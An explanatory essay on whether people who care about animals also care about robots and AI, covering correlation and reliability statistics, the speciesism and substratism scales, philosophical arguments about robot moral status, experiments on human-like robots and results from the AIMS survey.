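# Do People Who Care About Animals Also Care About Robots?

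## What would it mean for the two kinds of concern to go together, and how is each measured?

A person has moral concern for a being if they think its treatment matters for that being's own sake. Someone who objects to kicking a dog because it hurts the dog has moral concern for the dog, while someone who objects only because the dog belongs to a neighbour has concern for the neighbour. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can itself act rightly or wrongly. A newborn baby is a moral patient, and most people think a dog is too. A person's moral circle includes all the beings for which they have moral concern.

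That boundary has moved over history. People today extend concern to beings their ancestors would never have considered, according to *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, a review of the psychological research. Spain took steps in 2008 to give great apes basic rights such as a right to life. Robots and other AI systems are newer candidates for concern. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 academic works and found wide agreement among scholars that some artificial entities could warrant moral consideration in the future. They found far less research on what the public thinks. Some of the scholars they reviewed would protect robots because they think kindness to machines is good for human character. A person can support protection on those grounds without any moral concern for the robot itself, so support for "robot rights" in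 a survey doesn't necessarily show such concern.

### Averages, covariation and spillover

"Do people who care about animals also care about robots?" can mean at least three different things.

Whether people who care about animals also care about robots can be a question about averages, covariation or spillover. The question about averages is whether the public as a whole cares more about animals than about robots. A researcher can answer it by comparing two means, which could even come from separate groups of respondents. The question about covariation is whether individuals who score higher on concern for animals also tend to score higher on concern for robots, whatever the average level of each. Answering it requires both scores from the same people. The question about spillover is whether an increase in a person's concern for animals causes an increase in their concern for robots, and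 answering it calls for an experiment.

Averages and covariation are the easiest to confuse. The table shows how five invented respondents might rate their concern from 0 to 10. It lists their animal scores once, next to three sets of robot scores they might have given.

| Respondent | Animals | Robots, if the two rise together | Robots, if the two are unrelated | Robots, if one falls as the other rises |
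|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chloe | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Eva | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with animal score | | +1 | 0 | −1 |

All five people care more about animals than about robots in every column, and the average gap is always five points. In the "rise together" column, whoever cares more about animals also cares more about robots. In the last column, Eva cares the most about animals and the least about robots. A headline reporting that the public cares much more about animals than about robots would fit all three columns, so we can't infer from it whether the people who care more about animals also care more about robots.

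Real answers also show that the gap between two average scores is independent of how strongly the scores correlate. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) analysed 117 Americans' ratings of the moral standing of many kinds of beings. On a scale from 0 to 9, animals the researchers classed as high in sentience (the capacity to have positive and negative experiences) averaged 3.85, and those classed as low averaged 2.64. The two sets of scores correlated at .81, so people who rated one group higher tended to rate the other higher too. Human outgroups, such as foreign citizens, averaged 4.52, and environmental targets, such as coral reefs, averaged 3.53. That gap is slightly smaller, but the correlation was only .15, which can't be distinguished from zero in a sample of that size.

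Covariation also doesn't show whether there is spillover. If the two scores rise together because a general trait such as empathy lifts both, a documentary about pigs might still take Ana's animal score from 5 to 9 and leave her robot score at 0. Conversely, a campaign might raise everybody's animal and robot scores by one point each, and the correlation in the "unrelated" column would stay at exactly zero. *Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and artificial entities* points to evidence that many of the mechanisms at work between human groups also operate in people's relations with animals and with AI. These shared mechanisms are grounds for suspecting spillover and testing for it in an experiment, but they don't show that it occurs.

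### How to read a correlation

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to +1. Write x for a person's animal score, y for the same person's robot score, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

We get the top of the fraction by multiplying each person's distance from the animal average by their distance from the robot average, then adding up the products. In the "rise together" column, Ana is 2 below average on both, so her product is 4. The five products are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. The squared distances also add up to 10 for each set of scores, so the bottom is √(10 × 10) = 10 and r = 1. Because the averages are subtracted at the start, r doesn't show whether people care more about animals or robots.

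As a rule of thumb, psychologists often call a correlation (r) of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for in a straight-line prediction, which is 9% when r is .30 and 25% when r is .50. If the two scores are unrelated, someone whose concern for animals is above the median has a 50% chance of being above the median in concern for robots too. If the scores follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, that chance is about 53% when r is .10, 60% when r is .30, 67% when r is .50 and 80% when r is .80. So when r is .30, the two concerns tend to go together, but about 40% of people with above-median concern for animals have below-median concern for robots.

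The correlation also has sampling error. In a survey of 283 people, an observed r of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about .19 to .40. With 117 people, the interval runs from about .13 to .46. "Statistically significant" means only that zero is an implausible value for the correlation, so even a very weak correlation will be significant in a large sample.

Scores also contain noise, for example when a respondent misreads an item or has just watched a film about a lost dog. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between people rather than noise, and it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers commonly estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly people's answers to a scale's items correlate in a single sitting, or by giving the same people the same scale again some weeks later and comparing the scores.

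Random noise spreads the scores out, which enlarges the bottom of the fraction, and adds nothing on average to the top. It therefore pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The standard correction reverses this:

true r = observed r / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If a survey finds a correlation of .30 between concern for animals and concern for robots, and the two scales have reliabilities of .70 and .80, the product of the reliabilities is .56. Its square root, about .75, is the correlation these scales would produce even if the two attitudes matched perfectly. Dividing .30 by .75 gives a corrected correlation of .40. The correction also increases the uncertainty, so the interval of .19 to .40 from the 283-person survey becomes roughly .25 to .54.

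The formula assumes that the errors in the two scales are uncorrelated, which is often false in attitude surveys. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see. This habit, called acquiescence bias, pushes both scores in the same direction and can create a correlation between unrelated attitudes. Dividing by the reliabilities then makes that spurious correlation larger. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) may have encountered this bias in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, when they surveyed Americans about activism for AI. They included statements in favour of defending robots and AI, and statements in favour of protecting people against them, expecting people who agreed with one kind to disagree with the other. Instead, people who agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other, and the researchers dropped the items about protecting people. They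 suggest that the mixture of framings confused respondents, but acquiescence bias would produce the same pattern.

### The main instruments

On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues introduced, respondents place beings (a sample item is "chimpanzee") in one of four zones of moral concern. Singer, the philosopher who popularised the idea of an expanding moral circle in 1981, described a single line with some beings inside and the rest outside. Respondents put a being in the inner circle (3 points) if they feel "a moral obligation to ensure" its welfare and a personal responsibility for its treatment. They put it in the outer circle (2 points) if they feel moderate concern, in the fringes (1 point) if they feel minimal concern, and outside the boundary (0 points) if they think moral concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical".

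The sorting task has thirty items, three in each of ten categories ranging from family and friends through villains to plants, and totals can run from 0 to 90. In the first study, the average was 44.21 and alpha was .92. None of the items is a robot. Half or more of the categories are human, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean much concern for animals, and researchers who want to measure that have to score the animal items separately. Almost everyone put family and friends at the centre, so those scores hardly varied and can't correlate strongly with anything.

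A ten-item version keeps one being from each category. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues report an alpha of .84 for it in *Moral expansiveness short form*, but only a dolphin and a fish represent animals. Pauketat and Anthis made a twelve-item version, adding "robot" and "AI" to a list that also includes a chimpanzee and a chicken. This puts animals and machines on the same scale, so their average ratings can be compared. But the total score can't show whether the two kinds of concern go together, because it combines them.

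The Speciesism Scale measures concern for animals in reverse, so a high score means less concern. Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, tested 27 statements on 1,108 Americans and kept six. One is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Alpha was between .81 and .90 across samples. When 333 people took the scale again after four weeks, their two scores correlated at .88, so it measures something much more stable than a mood. More recently, Ruiz, Vera and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, gave it to 624 people in Tenerife, with answers from 0 to 10.

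Answers to some items on the speciesism scale can depend on factual beliefs as well as on how much the respondent thinks animals matter. One item is about whether it is morally acceptable to keep animals in circuses for entertainment, and a respondent who thinks circus animals live well may approve without thinking that animals matter less. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this problem with concrete items, but used them anyway because people often endorse a noble principle in the abstract and abandon it in a concrete case. Their first analysis also separated speciesism from ethical vegetarianism, the view that eating animals is wrong. The two correlated at only −.35, so diet is a poor substitute for the scale.

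The counterpart for machines is substratism, which means giving a being less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material. Pauketat and Anthis measured it with six items that they credit to Ladak and colleagues. Their sample item is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", which is the Speciesism Scale's first item with "artificial beings" in place of "animals". Respondents again answered from 1 to 7, and alpha was .89.

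Close wording is an advantage because any difference between the two answers is more likely to come from the beings than from the phrasing. But it also creates two problems for anyone who correlates the scales. First, five of the six items in each scale are worded in the same direction, so a respondent who agrees with everything will score as both speciesist and substratist. Second, the two sample items end with the same word, and someone who firmly believes that humans stand above all else will agree with both. The correlation will then partly reflect that view of humans rather than any particular attitude to animals or machines.

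Correcting for measurement noise changes the correlation only modestly when the scales are this reliable. With an alpha of .81 for speciesism and .89 for substratism, an observed r of .30 becomes .35. The correction matters more for very short measures, such as the two-item indices for animals and for substratism in the AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Other researchers have built a Moral Concern for Robot Scale or measured how long people hesitate before hitting a robot.

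Either a positive or a negative correlation can indicate that the two kinds of concern go together, depending on which measures a study pairs. In that case, speciesism should correlate positively with substratism, because both measure low concern, and negatively with a direct measure of concern for robots.

Concern is hard to measure through donations. Pauketat and Anthis let respondents donate some or all of a $2 bonus to a choice of organisations working to reduce the suffering of nonhumans. Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund received the most donations. Gifts to these organisations mostly reflect concern for animals, whatever the survey is about.

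### Present robots, future robots and AI that is sentient by stipulation

"Robot" is a much vaguer term than "chimpanzee". Harris and Anthis note that the word implies something humanoid to many people. Researchers may instead have in mind a vacuum cleaner, a chatbot or a simulation with no body. Pauketat and Anthis told respondents that "artificial beings" include computer programs, robots and "virtual copies of human brains", existing now or in the future. A respondent who pictures a brain copy while answering the substratism items is judging something very different from one who pictures a vacuum cleaner.

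The bigger difficulty is that concern for a being depends on two judgements: whether it can feel anything, and how much its feelings would matter. Few people dispute that dogs and pigs have feelings, so answers about them depend mostly on how much weight a person gives those feelings. Caviola and colleagues found that people valued members of some species less even after accounting for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. For present-day machines, answers depend mostly on whether a person thinks the machine can feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate ability to plan and act but little ability to feel. A person who cares deeply about every creature that can suffer may rate their concern for a robot at zero because they think it can't feel anything.

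People answer differently when asked about present and future AI. Pauketat and Anthis asked 283 people whether the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely). The average was 1.92 for artificial beings that existed in 2021 and 3.15 for future ones. The two answers correlated at .59, so a person's view of present AI accounted for only about a third of the variation in views of future AI, and some people's answers changed much more than others'. The answers about present AI also bunched near the bottom of the scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.35, against 1.97 for future AI. This bunching makes a correlation harder to detect. If nearly everybody gives today's robots the lowest score, animal lovers will look like everyone else on that question, even if the two groups would disagree about a machine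 that could suffer.

Researchers can ask respondents to suppose that an AI system can feel pleasure and pain, and then ask how people should treat it, so that respondents don't have to judge whether it is sentient. The literature calls such a system sentient AI, and *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* describes the issue as still hypothetical. The machine is then in roughly the same position as the pig, because its sentience is given and respondents only have to decide how much it counts.

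Asking respondents to assume that an AI is sentient works only if they accept the premise, and some probably don't. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments on perfectly human-like robots, which participants still saw as lacking consciousness and a soul because they are not biological organisms. The authors interpret this as people accepting a claim to consciousness from a carbon-based being but rejecting the same claim from a silicon-based one. A robot can be described as indistinguishable from a human without being stipulated to be sentient, so the experiments don't directly show that an instruction to assume sentience would fail. But they make it likely that some respondents read "suppose this AI can suffer", privately decide that it can't, and answer accordingly. Researchers can catch some of this by asking afterwards whether respondents believed the AI had feelings.

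The correlation between concern for animals and concern for machines can depend on whether respondents are asked about present robots or sentient AI. One respondent might give present robots no protection but protect a suffering machine as much as a suffering pig, while another might protect neither machine. Both would give the same answer about present robots. A survey that included many people of both kinds could therefore find almost no correlation between concern for animals and concern for present robots, but a strong one between concern for animals and concern for sentient AI, in the same sample.

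## Can someone consistently care about animals and not about robots?

Someone who would never kick a dog may see nothing wrong with kicking a robot dog. Whether those two attitudes are consistent depends on why the person thinks the dog matters. Philosophers disagree about why animals matter, and each of their answers leads us to expect a different relationship between people's concern for animals and their concern for robots. These expectations hold only if ordinary people reason roughly as the philosophers do, and many may not.

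In their review, Harris and Anthis found that scholars most often base moral consideration of artificial entities on sentience or consciousness. Others base it on autonomy, rationality or the ability to reason about right and wrong. Someone who used moral reasoning as the test could give moral consideration to an advanced robot but not to a dog.

### If concern depends on the ability to feel

On a sentience-based view, a being deserves concern for its own sake if it can feel. A person who thinks that dogs feel pain and that present robots don't is applying the same rule to both, so they can consistently care only about dogs. They would be inconsistent if they came to believe that some robot could feel but still gave its pain less weight than equal pain in a dog because the robot is made of silicon, which is called substratism.

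A person could also be inconsistent in how they decide what can feel. According to a post on Uppsala University's ethics blog, Birch and Andrews imagine a robot rat that behaves exactly like a real one, passes the same tests and has a neuron-for-neuron copy of a rat's brain. They argue that anyone who accepts certain signs as evidence of pain in the real rat must accept them in the robot. The philosopher Kathinka Evers replies that the change from carbon to silicon may need more attention than they give it. Someone who thinks feeling requires living tissue has a reason to treat the two rats differently, but someone whose only reason is that one of them is a robot has stopped applying the sentience rule.

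What pattern should we expect if everybody reasons this way? Suppose each person gives suffering a weight between 0 and 10, whoever suffers, and that these weights are spread evenly across the population. A person's animal score is their weight. Their robot score is the same number if they think robots can feel, and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that this belief has nothing to do with the weight. If q is the share of people who think robots can feel, the correlation between the two scores is:

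r = √[q / (4 − 3q)]

The correlation is .11 if 5% of people think robots can feel, .24 if 20% do, .45 if half do, and 1 if everybody does. All of these hypothetical people are consistent, and none is substratist. So if few people think robots can feel, the sentience-based view predicts a weak correlation between concern for animals and concern for present robots.

Researchers would learn more by asking about a machine that everyone believes can feel, but people are hard to convince. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study by Caviola and Ladak in which participants imagined a one-hour video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly colleague who turns out to be an AI. Participants also read that experts unanimously agree that Emma has real feelings. Even so, 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. Imagining a full year of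 contact with her barely raised the ratings. Giving her a human-like robotic body, or describing her as a digital copy of a human brain, raised her ratings only to the ant's level. People who don't believe Emma has feelings can consistently care about animals but not about her, though they may have trouble explaining why they reject the experts' unanimous view.

### The case against treating robots like animals

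Some philosophers think the comparison with animals is a mistake from the start. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals have things in common. People get attached to both, for example, and both can help us with our work. But they find the analogy misleading for thinking about the moral status of humanoid robots, about legal liability, and about how the treatment of robots affects the treatment of humans. Their argument about moral status goes roughly as follows:

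1. Animals have moral status because they can suffer.
2. Robots can't suffer, and future robots won't either. If engineers describe some state of a machine as suffering, they are using the word as a metaphor.
3. The moral status of animals therefore gives us no reason to grant moral status to robots.

Danaher (2019) gives the best-developed reply in *Are robots like animals?*. He objects that the second step is little more than an assertion. Nobody can directly observe feelings in another being, whether in a robot, a dog or another person, and he thinks behaviour is the best evidence we have. So he argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a sentient animal, and nothing else in its behaviour suggests otherwise, we should treat it as having moral status. Danaher calls this position ethical behaviourism. He doesn't claim that any current robot passes the test.

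It seems to succeed against the claim about future robots, because Johnson and Verdicchio would need more than a strong intuition to show that machines can never feel. As a test for sentience, though, ethical behaviourism has a serious weakness, which Birch calls the gaming problem. Caviola explains that an AI system can mimic human behaviour without having the capacities that produce it in humans. A chatbot that pleads for mercy may have learned to do so from millions of human descriptions of pain, whereas a dog that yelps has not.

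The evidence for animal feeling also goes well beyond behaviour. Philosophers once described animals as automatons and dismissed their cries as reflexes. According to *Does neural computation feel like something?*, evidence from behaviour, anatomy and evolution has since supported the common-sense view that animals are conscious. The paper adds that the same common sense leaves people vulnerable to programs designed to exploit it. A person can therefore take a dog's yelp seriously and discount a robot's without applying a double standard.

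Most people seem to discount an AI's displays of suffering. In an experiment by Allen and Caviola, participants could earn more money in a game by "harming" a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as if it were sentient. When harmed, it described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. The interaction was short and artificial, so the result may not apply to someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year.

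Animal lovers who agree with Johnson and Verdicchio would not care about robots, however the robots behave, while those who agree with Danaher would extend concern to robots as they become more lifelike. In a sample with both kinds of people, concern for animals could correlate more strongly with concern for a convincing robot pet than with concern for a factory arm.

### If concern depends on relationships

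Coeckelbergh and Gunkel take a social-relational approach, on which a being's moral standing depends on how it "is treated in actual social situations and circumstances", in Gunkel's words, rather than on a property such as sentience. Harris and Anthis counted 23 works that relied mainly on this approach and 16 that relied mainly on consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. The social-relational approach fits a case they also mention, in which the Japanese city of Nanto gave Paro, a care robot shaped like a seal, an entry in a household registry in 2010.

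On this view, a person who lives with a dog and has never met a robot can consistently care only about the dog. But someone who lives with a companion robot and has never met a pig can just as consistently care more about the robot than about pigs. One objection is that a pig suffers whether or not anyone has befriended it. A relational philosopher can answer that we never have direct access to another being's inner life, so a rule based on it offers little guidance. That answer is much less convincing for pigs than for chatbots, given how much we know about pigs' brains and behaviour.

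The relational view is more convincing as a description of how people behave. RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?* credits social, emotional and cultural relationships, rather than ethical theories, with driving animal welfare movements. Such relationships help explain why some communities eat cows but are horrified at the thought of eating horses. If people treat machines the same way, "animals" and "robots" are the wrong categories to compare. We should expect concern for pets to correlate with concern for companion robots, at least among people who have both or who form attachments easily. Concern for farm animals might be unrelated to either.

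In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) use attitudes to animals to consider how the public might view AI consciousness, highlighting psychological, social and economic factors. Krawczyk summarises the parallels in the article *Conscious AI, what will the world think?* People warm to chimpanzees, which have expressive faces, but see ants as little machines despite the remarkable things they do. Pigs and dogs are both highly intelligent, but people class pigs as livestock and dogs as pets. People may likewise treat an AI better if they see it as a companion rather than a commodity.

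According to Krawczyk, they predict that any acceptance of conscious AI will be slow and partial. They think the outcome is hard to forecast, and that eventual acceptance, continued denial and polarised attitudes are all possible. Caviola describes similar scenarios in his article, and adds that people may come to see AI systems as many see animals, as sentient but deserving only limited rights. Opinion was already split in his study with Ladak, where 44% of participants said that AI can never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. In an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola agreed with a host who expected society to settle the question through its behaviour, as it has with meat, long before theorists agree.

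A forecast this broad would be hard to prove wrong. The idea about roles is easier to test, but it is about how the public sorts beings, and we can infer little from it about which individuals care. A society could treat its companion AIs like pet dogs and its other AIs like farm animals even if the people who loved dogs weren't the ones who loved AIs.

### If cruelty matters because of its effect on people

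Kant held that we have no direct duties to animals, because they lack reason, but that we should still avoid cruelty to them because it makes us crueller to each other. *The Kant-inspired indirect argument for non-sentient robot rights* (Flattery, 2023) describes how several ethicists have extended this argument to robots that look like humans or animals. The best known is Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots* (Selinger) recounts how she noticed that people easily become attached to lifelike robots and proposed giving such robots some legal protection. She worries that cruelty to them encourages cruelty in general, though she doesn't think it harms the robots themselves.

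Johnson and Verdicchio doubt this argument too. Farmers and abattoir workers do violent things to animals for a living, and many of them are not violent towards people. If cruelty to robots did make people crueller, we could build robots that look less human and show no signs of suffering, which we can't do with animals. Danaher agrees that the comparison with animals adds little, since only evidence about robots can show what cruelty to robots does to people. He expects that evidence to be very difficult to collect.

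Under the indirect argument, a person can object to cruelty to dogs for the dogs' sake and to cruelty to robots for humanity's sake. A strict Kantian would object to both for humanity's sake. So if a survey found that the same people want laws against both kinds of cruelty, a shared belief about human character could explain it.

### One disposition, two attitudes or a trade-off

Philosophical views are about what people should care about, but a psychologist trying to explain what people actually care about can start from at least three rival hypotheses.

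Some people may be more inclined than others to care about outsiders in general, so that someone who is quick to care about foreigners is also quick to care about pigs and machines. Alternatively, concern for animals and concern for robots may be separate attitudes with separate causes, such as growing up with pets for the first and reading science fiction for the second. Or people who care more about animals may care less about robots, because they love nature and distrust machines for being artificial.

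| Hypothesis | Correlation with concern for present robots | Correlation with concern for sentient AI | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Positive, but weak if few people think robots can feel | Clearly positive | Both concerns rise with concern for human outsiders |
| Separate attitudes | Near zero | Near zero | Different traits and experiences predict each concern |
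| Trade-off | Negative | Negative, unless belief in the AI's suffering overcomes the distrust | Love of nature raises one concern and lowers the other |

There is some anecdotal evidence that concern for animals and concern for robots reflect a general disposition. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2025) notes that many of the philosophers and organisations working on AI consciousness come from animal studies. But these specialists have spent years thinking about the boundaries of moral concern, and may not resemble other people who care about animals. An animal advocate might also see robots as competitors for resources. Caviola lists wasted resources among the risks of wrongly believing that AI is sentient, because the time and money could have gone to humans or animals.

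The hypotheses can also be true together, and then a single correlation can be misleading. Suppose that a general disposition and a love of nature are unrelated to each other, and that together with random influences they shape both concerns. If all the variables are standardised, the correlation between the two concerns is the sum of two products:

r = (a₁ × b₁) + (a₂ × b₂)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the effects of the general disposition on concern for animals and for robots, and a₂ and b₂ are the effects of love of nature. If the disposition raises both concerns by .5, a₁b₁ is .25. If love of nature raises concern for animals by .5 and lowers concern for robots by .5, a₂b₂ is −.25. These cancel, so the correlation is zero, and a researcher could easily conclude that the two attitudes are unrelated. The researcher has to measure the traits as well as the two concerns to tell this case from one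 in which the attitudes really are separate.

### Robots that nobody could tell from humans

Could a bias against non-human beings explain low concern for both animals and robots? *Anti Robot Speciesism*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, reports experiments on perfectly human-like robots that seem relevant. In most of them, the researchers showed photographs of real people and told some participants that the person pictured was an advanced robot. The table gives one main result from each experiment. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists often call .2 small, .5 medium and .8 large.

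| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared | Averages | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort with a human, or with a human described as a robot (0–10) | 7.01 and 5.67 | .54 |
| 2 | 301 | Comfort shopping at a pharmacy staffed by either (0–10) | 9.11 and 5.35 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 201 | Rating of a health shop staffed by either (0–10) | 6.83 and 5.27 | .69 |
| 4 | 200 | Comfort with a robot in a shop, after a video arguing that robots can or can't have conscious minds (0–10) | 5.11 and 3.88 | About .45, calculated from the t-test |
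| 5 | 610 | Rating of a business staffed by a human or a human-like robot (0–10) | 6.44 and 5.67 | .30 |
| 6 | 519 | Moral concern for human-like robots in general, or for those sent to die in radioactive mines (0–100) | 51.14 and 35.32 | .57 |

The largest difference was in how far people thought the robot had consciousness and a soul. In the second experiment, participants rated a woman 8.60 out of 10 on this measure when they thought she was human and 1.68 when they thought she was a robot (d = 2.95). In the third, ratings of the robot as a living organism statistically accounted for much of this difference. But the researchers measured those ratings and didn't manipulate them, so they can't establish that the lack of biology caused it. The word "robot" also implies that the being is manufactured, new and probably somebody's property, and any of these could make shoppers uneasy.

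The experiments are weaker evidence about moral concern. Experiments 1 to 5 mostly measured comfort and opinions of a business, and someone can prefer a human pharmacist while thinking it wrong to hurt a robot one. Only the sixth measured moral concern, and it compared robots sent to work in radioactive mines with robots in general. Participants cared less about the mining robots and thought them less able to understand harm (40.05 out of 100, against 47.21 for robots in general). The researchers see a parallel with meat eating. In earlier research, people who saw kangaroos labelled as food animals judged them less capable of suffering. This suggests that people may excuse the use of animals and of machines in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether the same people do both.

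The fifth experiment comes closest to testing individual differences. Two days before the main survey, participants completed a scale of "trait speciesism". Those who scored above 4.4 out of 10, about 65% of the sample, rated the business 1.27 points lower if a robot worked there. The rest showed no significant difference. But the researchers had adapted the scale from the Speciesism Scale by replacing "animals" with "robots", so it didn't measure views on animals. The result shows only that people with a low opinion of robots' moral standing also react badly to a robot shop assistant. Even this pattern disappeared among participants who first thought the robot was human and learned the truth later.

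Bias against robots and bias against animals could both be common without being held by the same people. Suppose 70% of the public is speciesist and 70% is substratist. The share who are both could be anything from 40% to 70%, and would be 49% if the two biases were unrelated. An experiment that measures the average reaction to robots can't narrow that range, even if it finds a large effect. De Freitas and colleagues could have narrowed it by including the original animal items in the questionnaire that their 610 participants completed two days earlier, which would have given them both scores for each person.

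## Do people who show more concern for animals show more for robots in surveys?

De Freitas and colleagues had each person's score for robots but not for animals. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has both. Its first wave surveyed 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). People who showed more concern for animals also tended to show more for sentient AI. The link is probably modest, though, and some of it may come from the way people answer surveys.

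The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, studies the expansion of the moral circle and wants it to expand. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, says the institute sees this expansion as a key strategy for reducing "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Pauketat and Anthis call artificial sentience an important frontier for moral circle expansion. To guard against bias, the team registered its hypotheses and predictions before collecting the data. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021*, also published the raw answers, so anyone can redo the analysis. The institute's interests are more likely to affect how the team interprets a result than the result itself.

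### What respondents judged

The animal score is the average of two items. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and that animal welfare is "one of the most important social issues in the world today". They also rated the same two statements about the environment and nearly identical ones about AI. The table lists the animal score and the six AI scores that the researchers grouped under moral consideration.

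| Score | What respondents judged | Average share answering "no opinion" |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | The two statements above | 4% |
| Treatment of sentient AI | Six statements, for example that torturing sentient robots or AIs is wrong | 17% |
| Activism for sentient AI | Nine statements, for example in favour of legal rights | 18% |
| Protection from malevolence | Three statements, for example against vindictive punishment of sentient AI | 17% |
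| Caution | Three statements in favour of bans on developing AI sentience, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | 15% |
| Moral concern for AIs | How much concern they should show for each of eleven kinds of AI | – |
| Mind perception | How far current AI can feel emotions, think analytically and so on | – |

For the last two scores, people rated an amount rather than their agreement with a statement. The questions about eleven kinds of AI also didn't describe the AI as sentient. Five of the eleven were robots, including cleaning and factory robots, so the score from these questions comes closest to measuring concern for robots as people ordinarily picture them.

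### A positive link, except with caution

Pauketat and colleagues report that people who showed more moral consideration of animals and the environment tended to show more of it for sentient AI. They also write that all their moral consideration indices correlated positively with each other, but this presumably covers only the measures of concern. They list caution about developing sentient AI among the indices, yet report elsewhere that it didn't correlate with moral consideration of sentient AI.

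The results for caution probably differ because people have opposite reasons for it. One person may want to ban sentient AI because it could suffer, and another because it could threaten humans. If both kinds of people are common, support for a ban will tend to have little overall link to concern for AI. Also, two of the three caution items are about modified humans rather than AI, so support for these bans is a poor measure of concern for machines.

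Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the positive correlations may point to spillover and to a general expansion of the moral circle. I expect the institute's interests to matter most in this interpretation. Spillover is a causal claim, and the researchers say they can't directly infer causes from these data.

We can also learn little about the size of the link from its direction. After weighting the answers to match the population, the researchers had the equivalent of 942 respondents, enough to make even a correlation of .07 statistically significant.

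### The average gap between animals and AI

On average, respondents gave animals much more moral consideration than sentient AI. *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience* (Mendelová, 2023), a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, reanalysed the 2021 answers and found that about 87% of respondents would include animals in the moral circle, but only 37% would include sentient AI. About 79% considered animal welfare one of the most important social issues, compared with 25% for AI welfare.

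Pauketat and colleagues give a higher figure, 48%, for including AI in the moral circle because they left out people with no opinion. If that explains the whole difference between 48% and 37%, about 23% of respondents had no opinion.

From these percentages, at least half of respondents would include animals but not sentient AI. Even if everyone in the 37% who would include AI were also among the 87% who would include animals, that would leave 50% who would include only animals. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be 55%. These respondents either rejected including AI or didn't take a side.

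Such a large group limits how strong a positive correlation can be, but doesn't rule one out. Even if everyone who would include AI would also include animals, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers would be only .30. Nearly everybody includes animals, so we can't infer much about a person from the fact that they do. This limit is less strict for the seven-point scores, which distinguish people who strongly agree from people who somewhat agree.

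People don't seem to extend much of their concern for animals even to AI that resembles an animal. The second wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) covered 1,169 American adults in April and May 2023. It found no significant difference in moral concern between animal-like companion robots and human-like retail robots, or between exact digital copies of animals and AI personal assistants. An exact copy of an animal seems much more likely to be sentient than a personal assistant. Perhaps respondents didn't think of it that way, or cared more that the copy was digital than that it was a copy of an animal. These results are averages too, so they don't show whether people who care more about animals also care more about AI.

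### How strong is the link?

The researchers tested the average gap with an analysis of variance, and its results also allow a rough estimate of the correlation. The analysis covers everyone's ratings of sentient AI, animals and the environment on the same question. Ratings vary partly by entity, as when animals score higher than AI, and partly by person, since some people rate everything highly. The remaining variation combines random noise with individual preferences, such as one respondent's unusually strong preference for animals over AI.

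Pauketat and colleagues published the share of variation due to the kind of entity, called η²G, along with a test statistic, F. With n respondents and three ratings each, we can calculate the rest:

remaining share = η²G × (n − 1) / F

person's share = 1 − η²G − remaining share

average correlation ≈ (person's share − remaining share / 2) / (person's share + remaining share)

For the moral circle question in 2021, η²G was .240 and F was 875.85. The remaining share is .240 × 1,231 / 875.85 = .337, and the person's share is .423. The average correlation between the three ratings is (.423 − .169) / (.423 + .337) = .33. The table shows the same calculation for both questions in both waves.

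| Question | Wave | Due to kind of entity | Due to person | Remaining | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs in the moral circle | 2021 | 24% | 42% | 34% | .33 |
| Belongs in the moral circle | 2023 | 25% | 40% | 35% | .30 |
| Welfare is a top social issue | 2021 | 34% | 35% | 31% | .30 |
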